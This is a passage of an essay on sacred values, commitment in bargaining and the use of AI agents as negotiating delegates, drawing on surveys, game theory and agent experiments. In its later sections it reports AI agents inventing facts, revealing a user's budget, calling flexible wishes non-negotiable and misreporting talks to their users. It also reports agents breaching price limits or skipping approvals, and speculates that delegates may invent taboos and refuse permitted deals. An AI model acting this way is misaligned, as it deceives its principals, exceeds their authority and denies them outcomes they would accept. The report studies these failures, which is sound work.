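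Similar results have appeared outside the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. According to Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off*, Indonesian students at religious schools became less willing to compromise over Islamic law when researchers offered a material incentive. *Emerging sacred values* (Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues, 2009) found that offers of money to end Iran's nuclear programme increased disapproval among the Iranians who treated the programme as sacred. That study had only 75 participants, according to Scientific American.

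A larger study of Iranians, *Sacred values and conflict over Iran’s nuclear program* (Dehghani, Atran and colleagues, 2010), gave mixed results. The researchers recruited participants online, many of them living abroad, and in separate experiments asked 1,418 about nuclear energy and 579 about nuclear weapons. In every version of the proposed deal, Iran and Israel would both surrender their facilities to the United Nations. Some participants read that Iran would also receive $40 billion, and others that it would face further sanctions if it refused.

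About 14% of participants held nuclear energy sacred. Among them, the payment and the threat, which the researchers analyzed together, increased predicted anger and reduced approval. The evidence for lower approval was weak (one-tailed *p* = 0.041). Neither effect appeared for nuclear weapons, which 13% of participants held sacred.

Dehghani and colleagues suggest that Iranians connected nuclear energy more closely than nuclear weapons with sovereignty and religion. But the weapons experiment included only 75 people who held the programme sacred, compared with 193 in the energy experiment, so it could easily have been too small to detect an effect. A direct test of whether the reaction differed between energy and weapons was also inconclusive. In the energy experiment, payments and threats made no detectable difference to participants without a sacred value, whereas added benefits had softened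 such people in 2007. The study did not test symbolic concessions, because Israel gave up its own facilities in every version.

All these studies of payments come from overlapping groups of researchers, so an independent replication with both payments and symbolic concessions would be more useful than another survey by the same team. By contrast, researchers studying peace plans for Cyprus found that direct benefits, including monetary compensation, increased support for an agreement among both Greek and Turkish Cypriots. Both results can be true, because a payment can win over most of a population while enraging the minority that holds the issue sacred.

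### A ranking of possible agreements

Cavatorta, Groom and Sher (2025), in *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, looked for deals that both Israelis and Palestinians preferred to the status quo. They surveyed 1,197 Palestinians and 679 Israelis between March and May 2022, before the Hamas attack of October 2023 and the war in Gaza. Demands look more negotiable with their method than in the experiments with absolutists.

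The researchers built each deal from eight components, covering settlements, recognition of Israel as the nation-state of the Jewish people, a Palestinian state, freedom of movement, holy sites, capitals, prisoners and water. Each component either kept the current arrangement or replaced it with a specific alternative, which gives 256 possible deals. Each respondent ranked eight of them from best to worst and then placed the status quo in the ranking. The components varied independently across the deals each person saw, so the researchers could estimate how much each change affected the rankings.

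The calculation treats the value of a deal as a sum:

*V* = *β*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *β*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *β*<sub>8</sub>*x*<sub>8</sub>

Here *x* is 1 if the deal changes a component and 0 if it doesn't, and *β* is the average value a public puts on that change. The status quo therefore has a value of 0. In the model, a person ranks deal *j* first with probability exp(*V*<sub>*j*</sub>) divided by the sum of exp(*V*) over all the deals in the ranking, then chooses the second in the same way from the remaining deals, and so on. The researchers separately found the values of *β* that made the actual rankings most likely for Israelis and for Palestinians. A deal counts as mutually acceptable if *V* is above 0 for both publics.

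By this measure, 55 of the 256 deals were better than the status quo for both publics. All 55 included Palestinian recognition of Israel as the nation-state of the Jewish people, the change Israelis valued most. Ginges and colleagues had used a similar recognition as the taboo element in deals they put to Palestinian students and refugees. The rankings suggest that Palestinians as a whole would accept this largely symbolic act as part of some packages, and that no package could satisfy both publics without it. Respondents in Gaza even valued it positively in itself.

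The deal with the highest joint gains combined recognition with free movement, open access to holy sites and the release of some prisoners. It left settlement building, military control and the capitals unchanged. Both publics preferred a deal with recognition, free movement and access to holy sites over one with recognition, a Palestinian state and a new division of water.

These results are evidence against treating whole peoples as absolutists. The rankings also varied with experience. Among Israelis who had suffered violence in the conflict or knew someone who had, only 23 deals remained mutually acceptable (the paper's conclusion gives 29), compared with 99 among other Israelis. The difference arose mainly because the Israelis with this experience more strongly opposed a settlement freeze and a shared capital. A delegate working from old instructions could therefore misjudge a demand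 that its principal's later experiences had hardened.

The results are weaker evidence that nobody's demands are absolute. The model assumes that people can trade the components against one another, so it gives any refusal a finite weight, just as the agent in the burial-ground example valued the graves at 40. Averages can also hide a refusal. Suppose 70% of a public values a deal at 1 and the other 30% would never accept it, but the calculation records their refusal as −2. The average is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1, so the deal appears acceptable. In the survey, 25% of Israelis and about 5% of Palestinians ranked the status quo above all eight deals they saw. Some of them may have had absolute objections, while others may just have disliked those deals.

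None of the eight components concerned the right of return, which more than 80% of the refugees in the 2007 study held sacred. The deals also didn't offer money or an apology, so the rankings can't be used to tell whether a payment would have made absolutists less willing to accept a deal or whether an apology would have made them more willing. Many of the 55 deals also leave disputed claims untouched. The deal with the highest joint gains doesn't require either side to renounce Jerusalem, so a Palestinian could rank it first and still believe that no amount of money would justify giving up the city.

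## Delegation as a way of committing to a demand

The people in these surveys judged deals without negotiating against anyone. In real bargaining, each side bases its offers partly on how firm the other seems, so a principal may gain by sending a delegate who is firmer than the principal would be. This argument for hardening predates AI delegates by decades. Its standard cases are prices, tariffs and military threats, and applying it to sacred values requires further argument.

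### An agent who cannot yield

At any price within a bargaining range, at least one side would have conceded more rather than lose the deal, and both sides know it. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a party can settle the price in its own favour by giving up its freedom to concede. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. If he merely says he will go no higher, the seller has little reason to believe him, because the buyer would still gain by paying $17,000. But if he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, a price of $17,000 would cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who knows about the bet must then accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

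An agent can commit a buyer to a limit, as the bet does. If a board of directors authorises its agent to pay at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months, the agent cannot pay more, however good the seller's arguments are. Schelling also described agents with their own reasons to be firm. An insurance company's threat to sue over a car accident is more credible than a private citizen's, because the company has to protect its reputation for the next accident.

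The agent hardens the board's position, since the directors would have paid $17,000 if they had negotiated in person. They want the harder position because they expect the seller to give way before they lose anything by it.

### The tunnel as a game of chicken

In the burial-ground example, the payment for the tunnel can be anywhere from 30 to 55. Suppose the company has already agreed to the recognition and the apology, and the parties always settle on the midpoint of the range open to them. Without any commitment, the payment is 42.5 and each side gains 12.5.

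If the company can see that the community's delegate cannot accept less than 50, the range of acceptable payments shrinks to 50–55 and the payment rises to 52.5. The community gains 22.5 and the company 2.5. If only the company commits, with a cap of 35, the payment is 32.5, and the community gains 2.5 and the company 22.5. If both commit, no payment satisfies both mandates. The table gives the community's gain first.

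| | Company sets no cap | Company caps the payment at 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Community sets no limit | 12.5 and 12.5 | 2.5 and 22.5 |
| Community insists on at least 50 | 22.5 and 2.5 | 0 and 0 |

This is a game of chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. Each side does best by holding firm when its opponent is flexible, but if the opponent holds firm, its best response is to give way and take the 2.5.

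The advantage therefore goes to whoever commits first and lets the other know. Schelling imagined two people who bargain by post and whose signed offers are binding. If each signs before the other's letter arrives, there is no sale. Two principals take the same risk if each commits a delegate to a mandate before learning the other's.

The size of that risk depends on how often each side commits. Let *q* be the probability that the company sets its cap. The community expects 22.5(1 − *q*) if it insists on 50, and 12.5(1 − *q*) + 2.5*q* if it sets no limit. These are equal when *q* = 0.8, and the same calculation holds for the company. So if each side commits 80% of the time, neither can gain by changing its own behaviour alone, which makes this an equilibrium. The talks then fail in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases, and each side gains 4.5 on average instead of 12.5. Milder limits, such as a minimum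 of 40 and a cap of 45, would avoid this damage and still produce a payment of 42.5.

In practice, a party that has committed to a demand can usually back down, but it loses something by doing so. Dutta (2023) models this loss in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*. If both sides have committed and the community would lose the equivalent of 2 in embarrassment by dropping its limit, it would still drop the limit, because a deal under the company's cap is worth 2.5. To hold out against a company that won't move, the community needs a commitment that it would lose more than 2.5 by breaking.

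### What the other side has to know

The community gains from its limit only if the company knows about it and believes it will stay in place. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) shows that when players send agents under contracts that are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them and knows that everyone else does, the contracts can make any Pareto-optimal outcome the only equilibrium free of empty threats. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Every payment for the tunnel between 30 and 55 qualifies. Visible delegation can therefore support cooperation as well as hardening, and in principle the delegates could settle on 42.5 as securely as on 52.5.

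Hidden contracts are much weaker commitments, because the company's offers cannot respond to a mandate it cannot see. A secret minimum of 50 would only make the delegate reject an offer of 45 that the community would have liked, so the community has no reason to set one, and the company can work this out. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued that unobservable contracts cannot serve as commitments when everyone knows that principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and that some contract solves the usual problems of motivating an agent. He expected these conditions to fail in most real cases. For example, a lawyer who earns a share of any payment above 40 may be predictably stubborn even if the company never reads the contract. An AI delegate earns no fee and gains nothing by working less, so Katz's result may fit it better than it fits a lawyer.

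Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, found a way around the problem when the other side can see that a principal has hired a delegate but can't see the contract's terms. In their example, one player makes either a low offer, which gives him $5 and the other player $1, or a high offer, which gives him $1 and her $5. If she rejects the offer, both get nothing. If she responds herself, she would accept $1, so he makes the low offer. She can instead pay for a delegate with a "tough" contract, which rewards only rejecting the low offer or accepting the high one, or a "weak" contract, which rewards accepting either.

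A first player who faces a delegate should make the high offer if he thinks the chance of a tough contract is at least four in five. Koçkesen and Ok argue that he should be nearly certain the contract is tough, because nobody would pay a delegate to accept $1 they could have had for free. This inference is weaker for AI delegates. They cost little to hire, and people use them to save time, so a company that meets one can't infer much about its mandate.

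A minimum price is a natural way to commit to a demand. *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* considers a seller who hires an intermediary and concludes that, when the contract works as a commitment, the seller can gain substantially by setting a minimum price and paying commission only above it.

### Firmness that comes from home

Negotiators can also be firm because of the people they represent. Schelling described union officials who persuade their members that the employer can afford $2 an hour and that any negotiator who gets much less is incompetent. The officials then cannot accept $1.60 even if they want to.

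Putnam defines a negotiator's "win-set" as the set of agreements that would win ratification at home. A large win-set makes agreement more likely but makes the negotiator easier to push around. Suppose just over half of the burial-ground community would settle for 30, two thirds would settle for 50, and the last holdout wants 60. If a simple majority can ratify, the range stays at 30 to 55. A two-thirds rule narrows the range to 50 to 55 and raises the payment to 52.5, and a unanimity rule makes a deal impossible.

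American negotiators have often used this kind of leverage. During the Panama Canal Treaty talks, the Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the result. The dispute over sovereignty of the Falklands shows the danger. Before the war, one government or the other rejected several tentative agreements for domestic reasons. In Putnam's view, war became virtually inevitable once it was clear that the British and Argentine win-sets did not overlap.

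Fixed instructions can harden a position even if nobody intends to bluff. Suppose the community is considering two packages, A with legal title to the ground and B with a larger payment. Of its members, 45% want A and would rather have no deal than B. Another 45% want B and would rather have no deal than A. The remaining 10% prefer B but would accept A. Either package would win 55% of the vote against no deal. If the members vote beforehand on which to seek, B wins. A delegate told to accept only B will then turn down an offer of A, even though 55% of the members would have ratified it. Putnam uses this pattern to show that binding instructions can rule out deals that both sides would approve.

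In laboratory experiments reported in *Bargaining through agents*, Schotter and colleagues (2000) found that bargainers wasted substantially more of the possible gains when agents negotiated for them than when they negotiated themselves. They offer this as a reason why bargaining works so well face to face in the laboratory but often breaks down outside it, where agents usually negotiate. According to *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?*, the dominant view is that lawyers prolong and escalate their clients' conflicts. But a client can also commit to moderation by choosing a lawyer known for being reasonable. Neither paper deals with sacred values or AI delegates.

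### Declaring the tunnel taboo

A minimum of 50 with no principle behind it is hard to defend, because the company will ask why 49 won't do. Schelling thought commitments usually needed such a principle. He found it hard to imagine a union firmly committed to $2.07½ an hour, since $2.02¼ would do nearly as well, but he thought a union could commit itself to profit sharing or cost-of-living increases. A party that stakes a principle on the outcome may convince the other side that it would accept a stalemate rather than discredit the principle.

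A sacred value suits this purpose well. Suppose the community announces that any tunnel beneath the dead is taboo, although it would accept one for 30 with recognition and an apology. An unconditional taboo would end the talks, since the detour is too expensive. So the community tells the company that its elders could lift the taboo only in return for restitution of at least 50 for the care of the graves. The company faces the same range as before, 50 to 55, but now has to haggle over a religious obligation. It may also be afraid to test the claim with a lower offer, which a sincere community might take as an insult.

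Principals who can gain in this way have a reason to overstate what is sacred to them. The company can do the same by declaring that paying more than 35 would violate its principle of treating all landowners equally. The two invented principles then conflict, as the two numbers did.

Overstatement can also make the real demand less credible. Schelling warned that a concession may expose an earlier commitment as a fraud and make the adversary doubt the next one. If the community gives way on the tunnel, the company may decide that the community's refusal of the surface route was also a bluff, and offer 90 for it. That refusal was real and needed no commitment to support it, so the tactic adds firmness only to things the community would trade.

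Writing an overstated taboo into a mandate creates a further difficulty. If the community admits in the prompt that the taboo is partly for show, it can't let the company read the prompt. But without that admission, the delegate may reject a payment of 45 with a full apology, which the community would gladly have accepted.

### What an AI delegate changes

An AI delegate seems well suited to Schelling's tactic because its instructions are written down. The community can show the company the entire system prompt, but it can't show what its own lawyer privately thinks.

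A community can also share its delegate's instructions with other communities. Schelling noted that a union negotiating with many employers can stake its reputation on one wage deal more convincingly than an employer with a single plant, because a concession would hurt the union in its other negotiations. A hundred communities using the same published mandate could tell a pipeline company that a concession to one would be a concession to all. But with the prompt and access to the same model, the company could rehearse the negotiation hundreds of times and look for wording that gets past the limit.

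An AI delegate doesn't get tired or worry about its career. This removes one cause of moderation, since human agents who are rewarded more for reaching a deal than for its terms have a reason to avoid stalemate. It also removes a cause of firmness. Schelling's diplomats made themselves unable to concede by ensuring that the public would accuse them of appeasement if they did. An AI delegate doesn't fear that accusation, so its firmness depends on how reliably it follows its instructions.

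### Survey experiments on automated threats

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested whether people find a threat more convincing when a machine would carry it out. The paper starts from the game of chicken, in which a driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the car. A leader who threatens nuclear war still has to choose to start it, which may be suicidal. A computer would carry out the threat regardless, unless it was programmed to take that into account. The Soviet Union's "Dead Hand" system only partly automated the decision. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and it had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker.

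In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia invades Estonia, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. Some participants read that Putin would make the final decision, and others read that an AI system would launch automatically. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order. In the automated version, they also confirm that the system is on.

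The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 British participants. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read about the other threat, and the risk of an accidental launch more than 13 points higher. They were also less willing to cross Putin's red line, with 20% strongly opposed, compared with 10.9% of the other group. Still, between 42% and 47% in the two groups supported crossing it.

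A second experiment, with about 1,060 people in February 2024, removed the sentences saying who would make the final decision. The automated threat was again more credible, but it no longer had a statistically significant effect on willingness to back down.

In the third experiment, in October 2024, 117 British Members of Parliament saw both versions in random order. They were about nine points less likely to support crossing the red line when the threat was automated (*p* ≈ 0.02). But they put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike at about 39% in both versions and didn't think automation made an accident significantly more likely.

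So the politicians became more willing to yield without finding the threat more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two possible explanations. The politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates, partly because nobody can reason with a computer as they might with a person, or they may have thought an unprecedented automated threat would give them a better excuse for backing down. Both explanations differ somewhat from Schelling's, in which the other side yields because it believes the commitment.

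These results offer limited support for the idea that a machine can make a demand more effective. They concern nuclear war, where even a small added risk is much more frightening than a failed pipeline deal. The participants also read about an imaginary launch system with a fixed trigger. The results don't show how language models behave in simulated crises.

### Secret rewrites and the value of a telephone

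Intelligence agencies assured the participants that the automated system was switched on. A pipeline company reading the community's prompt has no such assurance that the delegate is using that prompt, or that the community has not given the delegate other instructions that override it.

Even if the prompt is genuine, the community can rewrite it in a minute without telling anyone, whereas Schelling's board can't meet for months. If the company refuses to pay 52.5 and waits until the community relents and settles at 42.5, it gains 12.5 instead of 2.5. Ignoring any losses from delay, waiting is the better choice whenever the chance of a rewrite is above 2.5/12.5, or 20%. The community's limit therefore works only if the company is at least 80% sure that the prompt will stay as it is.

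It also matters when a contract can be changed. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* examines two competing firms whose owners can renegotiate their managers' contracts before those contracts become common knowledge. The contracts keep their strategic value, and the firms can even use them to reach the highest joint profit. Koçkesen and Ok, by contrast, assume that nobody renegotiates after the game begins, which is when the community would be tempted to do so.

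Schelling's essay mentions bank vaults with time locks, and a prompt could have one too. An independent company could store the prompt, run the delegate and refuse all changes until a fixed date. That would deal with both the fake text and the secret rewrite. But a third party can also become part of the negotiation. In the house example, the seller can offer the person holding the bet a small sum to release the buyer, and threaten to sell for $16,000 otherwise, which would leave that person with nothing. The company would need to have so much to lose from releasing anyone that neither side could persuade it to.

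The parties may also decide not to lock in their demands. If both commit at random, as in the earlier calculation, each gains 4.5 on average. If both delegates can consult their principals and neither principal sets a limit, each gains 12.5. Each side would still like to commit while the other stays flexible, so they need to agree before the talks that both delegates can refer offers back. Putnam notes that negotiators sometimes demand that the other side secure room for manoeuvre at home before talks begin.

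Rival states have shown a similar interest over nuclear weapons, where a clash would be far worse. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* reports that American defence legislation for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 not to give AI authority over these decisions. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, Russia has made no such pledge.

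Being able to consult the principal has an additional use when the demand is sacred. The community can fix a minimum payment before the talks, but it can't judge an apology that the company hasn't written yet. Suppose the company offers 45, a better apology than anyone expected, and legal title to the ground. A delegate committed to a minimum of 50 would reject this, while one that could call the community might learn that its members wanted the title more than the extra money. Being able to call also weakens the community's bargaining position on price, because a company that knows about it can answer every refusal by asking the delegate to check with the community.

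## How much of the principal reaches the AI delegate

A firm delegate helps the burial-ground community only if it is firm about the right things. The community has to put its values into words, and the delegate has to interpret those words and act on them while the company argues with it and hurries it. A demand can soften, harden or vanish at each step. The experiments that trace people's wishes through these steps concern used cars, household goods and trading games, not sacred values, so they show only how well instructions convey ordinary aims.

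### What people leave unsaid

Suppose the community's mandate protects the graves, permits a tunnel if it comes with recognition and an apology, and asks for at least 30 for the pasture. Nobody mentions the path along which mourners carry the dead, because nobody has ever tried to buy it. During the talks, the company asks to fence off the path for a service road and adds 3 to the payment. Nothing in the mandate forbids this, so the delegate agrees. Anyone from the community would have stopped the talks, so the delegate has moderated one of the community's demands without ever having been told of it.

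Imas, Lee and Misra's *Agentic Interactions* (2026) treats the prompt as what economists call an incomplete contract, an agreement that leaves some situations uncovered, because no principal can give instructions for every contingency. A human agent's contract has gaps too, but a lawyer who grew up in the valley would know about the path without being told.

Sacred values are especially likely to fall into these gaps. People preparing to bargain think about what they might trade and at what price, so things they have never imagined selling don't come to mind. Asking about them directly can also cause offence. Fiske and Tetlock argue that some comparisons destroy what they compare. If so, "How much would you want for the path?" is a bad interview question. "Is there anything here that the company must not touch?" is better, but it still works only if someone remembers the path.

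A harmless version of this problem occurred in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which the company's Claude models bought and sold employees' belongings. One agent bought its principal the exact model of snowboard he already owned. Employees had instructed their agents in an interview that took less than ten minutes, and few people would think to tell a shopping agent what they already own.

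A model can try to fill such gaps from its general knowledge. It has presumably processed a lot of text about funerals and might guess that the path matters. But it can also make up details. While arranging an outing with an employee's dog, one agent in the same experiment falsely said it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a person chatting online. A delegate could similarly invent a taboo and refuse to lease the pasture beside the graves, even if the community would gladly lease it.

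### Instructions written in advance

Even when people mention a value, they may instruct a machine to act differently than they would themselves. In 2019, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch found that people cooperated more when they programmed an agent to act for them than when they acted directly. Zhu and colleagues cite similar evidence from collective-risk dilemmas, in which a group has to contribute enough to avert a shared loss. If the same happened in bargaining, people would write mandates milder than the positions they would take themselves. But contributing to a common fund is quite different from conceding to an opponent, and a principal who expects the other side to give way has a reason to write a tougher mandate.

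Writing can also harden a demand. This seemed to happen in the logging role-play, where a passionate statement of principles made deadlock more common among pairs with good prospects in court. A community drafting a mandate about its dead would probably write a similar statement. Human negotiators can calm down during the talks, but an AI delegate receives the same passionate text at every turn.

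According to *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), Köbis and colleagues (2025) found that people request more dishonesty when they can give a machine vague instructions, such as a high-level goal or training examples, than when they must direct each action. Machines were also much more likely than human delegates to carry out fully unethical instructions. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a related preference for agents that are secretly dishonest by design.

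A vague mandate could make a delegate either less firm or more firm. A community short of money might tell its delegate to "do what is best for the valley", which would let it profit from the surface route without anyone giving the order to sell the graves. If it said "get the best price, whatever that takes", the delegate might invent a religious objection to tunnels. Cheating for money is not the same as betraying a sacred value, so this is only an analogy. In both cases, though, a vague goal lets people avoid writing down something they would be ashamed to write. They could not avoid it if they had to name the surface route in the mandate and state whether the delegate may accept it.

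### One used car, several hundred authors

Imas and colleagues measured how much it matters who writes an AI agent's instructions when everyone wants the same thing. Each participant wrote a "strategic playbook" for an agent that would buy a 2020 Toyota Camry and another for an agent that would sell it. Without a deal, the seller would get $18,000 by trading the car in, and the buyer would pay a dealer $22,000, so any deal created $4,000 for the two sides to divide. Participants could run as many trial negotiations as they liked before submitting their prompts. Their agents then bargained with other participants' agents. A participant whose two agents gained $2,000 on average earned a $2 bonus. In a separate task, people bargained with each other over the same car in real time.

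The sample sizes, 299 participants for the task with agents and 304 for the task between people, come from eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary of the study by a company that sells simulated shoppers. The summary should be read with some caution, because eLLMo uses the study to promote its product and wrongly says that the people who bargained in person also wrote instructions.

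A language model can respond differently to the same prompt, so the results would have varied somewhat even with identical playbooks, but they varied much more than that. According to eLLMo, who wrote the two playbooks accounted for about 73% of the variation in how the agents divided the $4,000. It also reports that the variance was 16.5% higher than among people bargaining directly, which makes the standard deviation about 8% larger. *Agentic Interactions* itself claims only that the spread was, "if anything", greater with agents.

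The agents had no information about the people who wrote their prompts, yet the writers' gender and personality helped predict the results. The writers' measured characteristics explained about 16.9% of the variation, while the text of the prompts, which Imas and colleagues converted into numbers, explained 63%. The measured traits therefore did not account for most of the wording's predictive power. The researchers also found that people differed in "machine fluency", the ability to get an agent to pursue one's own aims.

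The agent is therefore not a copy of its author. eLLMo reports that women did worse than men when they sold the car in person, but women's selling agents did better than men's. These are group averages, so they don't show that any particular woman's agent was firmer than she was. They do suggest that how a person bargains face to face is a poor guide to how their agent will bargain.

The experiment gave everyone the same aim, so it can't show how well people convey different aims to their agents. Its main lesson for the burial ground is that two members who care equally about the graves could end up with delegates that differ in firmness because the members write differently.

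In this study, fairness comes closest to being lost when people delegate to agents. According to eLLMo, about 35% of the deals between people split the gain equally, compared with only about 14% of the agents' deals. eLLMo suggests that the agents followed the norm of an equal split only when the person instructing them had thought to include it. People may also have left it out on purpose, because their task was to write an effective strategy. But those who bargained in person also had a financial reason to push for more, and many still chose an equal split.

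### Sixty-nine employees and their belongings

Anthropic's experiment found that the way people instructed their agents had much less influence. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, their prices and how they wanted their agents to behave. Each employee's answers went into their agent's system prompt, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then traded on the company's messaging platform without consulting anyone. In the market whose deals were honored, they made 186 worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees later met to exchange the goods.

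Some employees asked for a friendly style, and others wanted their agents to bargain hard. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for the items they sold, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher on average. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the difference shrank to about $1 and could easily have been chance (*p* = 0.275). Aggressive sellers were not significantly more likely to sell an item, and aggressive buyers did not pay significantly less.

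One explanation is that numbers are easier for agents to follow than attitudes. An agent can post an asking price and check every offer against a minimum. "Negotiate hard" gives it no figure, so the model has to decide at each turn how much to concede, and may fall back on its own habits. Instructions about tone did come through clearly. An employee called Rowan asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck. Bargaining for a folding bicycle priced at $75, the agent described wiping away a tear, offered $55 and then accepted $65, halfway between the two. A delegate negotiating over a burial ground could likewise speak movingly about the ancestors and then accept a halfway compromise.

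A person who wants a hard bargainer may ask for more money for the same reason. The asking price would then convey some of their firmness to the agent, and adjusting for it would remove that effect. Anthropic also did not assign the styles at random, and it used Claude to judge from the interviews who had asked for aggression. So it found only that a request for aggression added no detectable benefit beyond the price a person had already stated.

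Anthropic acknowledges that its result is in some tension with that of Imas and colleagues. Several differences between the two experiments could explain the tension.

| | Agentic Interactions | Project Deal |
|---|---|---|
| Who prepared the instructions | Participants wrote their own playbooks | Claude interviewed participants, and their answers shaped the prompts |
| Trial runs | As many as participants wanted | None described |
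| What the agents traded | The same car every time | Over 500 different items |
| How the study measured instructions | The whole text of the prompt | Whether the person asked for aggression |
| Effect of a better model | Little difference | Better prices and more deals |

A playbook can include instructions on what to offer first, how fast to concede and when to walk away. If such instructions caused the differences in the car negotiation, both results are consistent with the idea that specific instructions carry over to the agent better than a general attitude does. Neither study tested this directly.

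Style may also matter more when the bargaining is tougher than it was among colleagues. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition in which people wrote prompts for agents that negotiated with one another. MIT Sloan reports that aggressive agents sometimes won better terms but reached impasse more often. Those impasses would count as hardening if the principals would have accepted the deals their agents lost.

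A general description of the principal can also convey something about their limits. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) notes that most studies of shopping agents supply explicit limits, such as a budget, and check whether the agent obeys them. Its buying agents received only a verbal profile of the buyer, yet a seller could infer from their conversation how much the buyer was willing to pay. So a delegate that never states the community's minimum might still reveal roughly where it lies.

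### Mistakes that principals don't see

In two of the four markets that Anthropic ran in parallel, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, and the median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku, to the same buyer. Employees later rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, with 4 as balanced, and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of these markets and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their overall results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance.

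People can't easily notice a loss when they don't know what another agent would have achieved. When sacred values are at stake, this makes it more difficult to detect a delegate that hardens demands than one that moderates them. If the delegate concedes too much, the community will see the trench through its burial ground or the fence across its path. But if the delegate rejects an offer of a tunnel and an apology, the community may learn only that the talks failed, and may even praise the delegate for its loyalty.

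### Advisers, coaches and delegates

In the chip-trading experiment by Zhu and colleagues, players gave the AI delegate no instructions. They received private values for their chips and could use a ready-made delegate in each game. Groups with access to the delegate achieved about 62% of the largest possible joint gain, compared with about 54% in an earlier experiment without AI. That difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for tests of three forms of help (*p* = 0.10). Groups with an adviser or a coach did about as well as groups without AI.

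The delegate's apparent advantage came from the kind of trades it proposed. Unassisted players tended to make cautious one-for-one chip swaps, which they regarded as fair, while the delegate proposed larger, less even trades that often benefited both sides. Players with an adviser sent its suggested offer unchanged about 71% of the time, and players with a coach kept their own first offer about 70% of the time. Zhu and colleagues think players filtered out many of the valuable but complicated trades through these choices.

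A habit that costs money in a chip game could protect the path in the valley. A member of the community who saw the proposed fence across it would probably object at once, even though nobody had thought of the path while writing the mandate. People often find it easier to recognise a violation than to list every possible one in advance. An adviser gives them a chance to object, while a delegate of the kind Zhu and colleagues tested doesn't.

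Players seemed to want this control. When asked which help they would choose for another game, 44% preferred the adviser and 19% the delegate. Even in games with the delegate, they used it for 49% of the offers they made but only 26% of their answers to other people's offers. A community could likewise let the delegate make proposals but keep the power to accept offers for itself. The delegate could still give away the path, though, if it proposed doing so and the company accepted.

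### When the talks begin

A delegate may understand its mandate and still act against it under pressure from the other side. In a rental negotiation described in *Loyal Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 disclosed the user's budget and lease constraints. In financial-advice scenarios, it changed its recommendations after reading false endorsements and claims of urgency, although it had information on how much cash the users needed. A company could try similar methods on the community's delegate, perhaps claiming that every neighbouring village had already accepted the surface route and that the offer would expire at noon.

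Agents can also make a demand sound firmer than it is. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models in seven games, including car sales and the division of camping supplies. In some runs, the agents worked from a complete written description of what their users wanted. In others, one agent had to learn what its user wanted by talking to them. Another language model played this user and had to approve any deal.

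Agents told the other side that a flexible wish was a fixed limit in 17.35% of runs with a user and 2.92% of runs without one. One user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and warned the agent not to invent a stricter limit, but the agent told the other side that the figure was "non-negotiable". Pan and colleagues call this preference hardening. The term describes what an agent tells its opponent, so the agent may still accept a lower offer later. Users who talk more may also express a greater number of flexible wishes for an agent to exaggerate, which could explain part of the increase.

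This exaggeration was almost unrelated to how much the agents earned. It could do harm in a dispute over something sacred, because if a delegate calls the grazing rent, the date of the apology and the graves all non-negotiable, the company cannot tell which one really is non-negotiable for the community.

Talking to the user helped in other respects. The party with a user earned 13.7% more on average, even though the agents without users had the full description from the start. An agent gained nothing if its user only gave replies such as "I'll leave it to you", and gained 7% if its user gave real answers but only before the talks. Conversation may convey things that a written brief doesn't, or the simulated users may have pushed their agents harder.

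But in about 13% of runs, the agents also misreported the talks to their users or left out an important alternative. The rate was 46% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra. In one case, an agent urged its user to accept a deal because the seller would not lower the price, although the seller had never said so. The burial-ground community's delegate could similarly report that the company would never apologise, although nobody had asked it to. The members might then give up on the tunnel, believing that the company had refused their condition.

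## Concessions the principal did not authorise

A community that abandons the tunnel because its delegate misreported the talks has still made the decision itself, but if the delegate makes an unauthorised concession, the community may learn of it only after the delegate has signed. In experiments, language-model agents have breached price limits and gone ahead without required approvals. There is much less evidence on sacred values, and some of it suggests that agents would refuse too much rather than too little.

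### Discretion and authority

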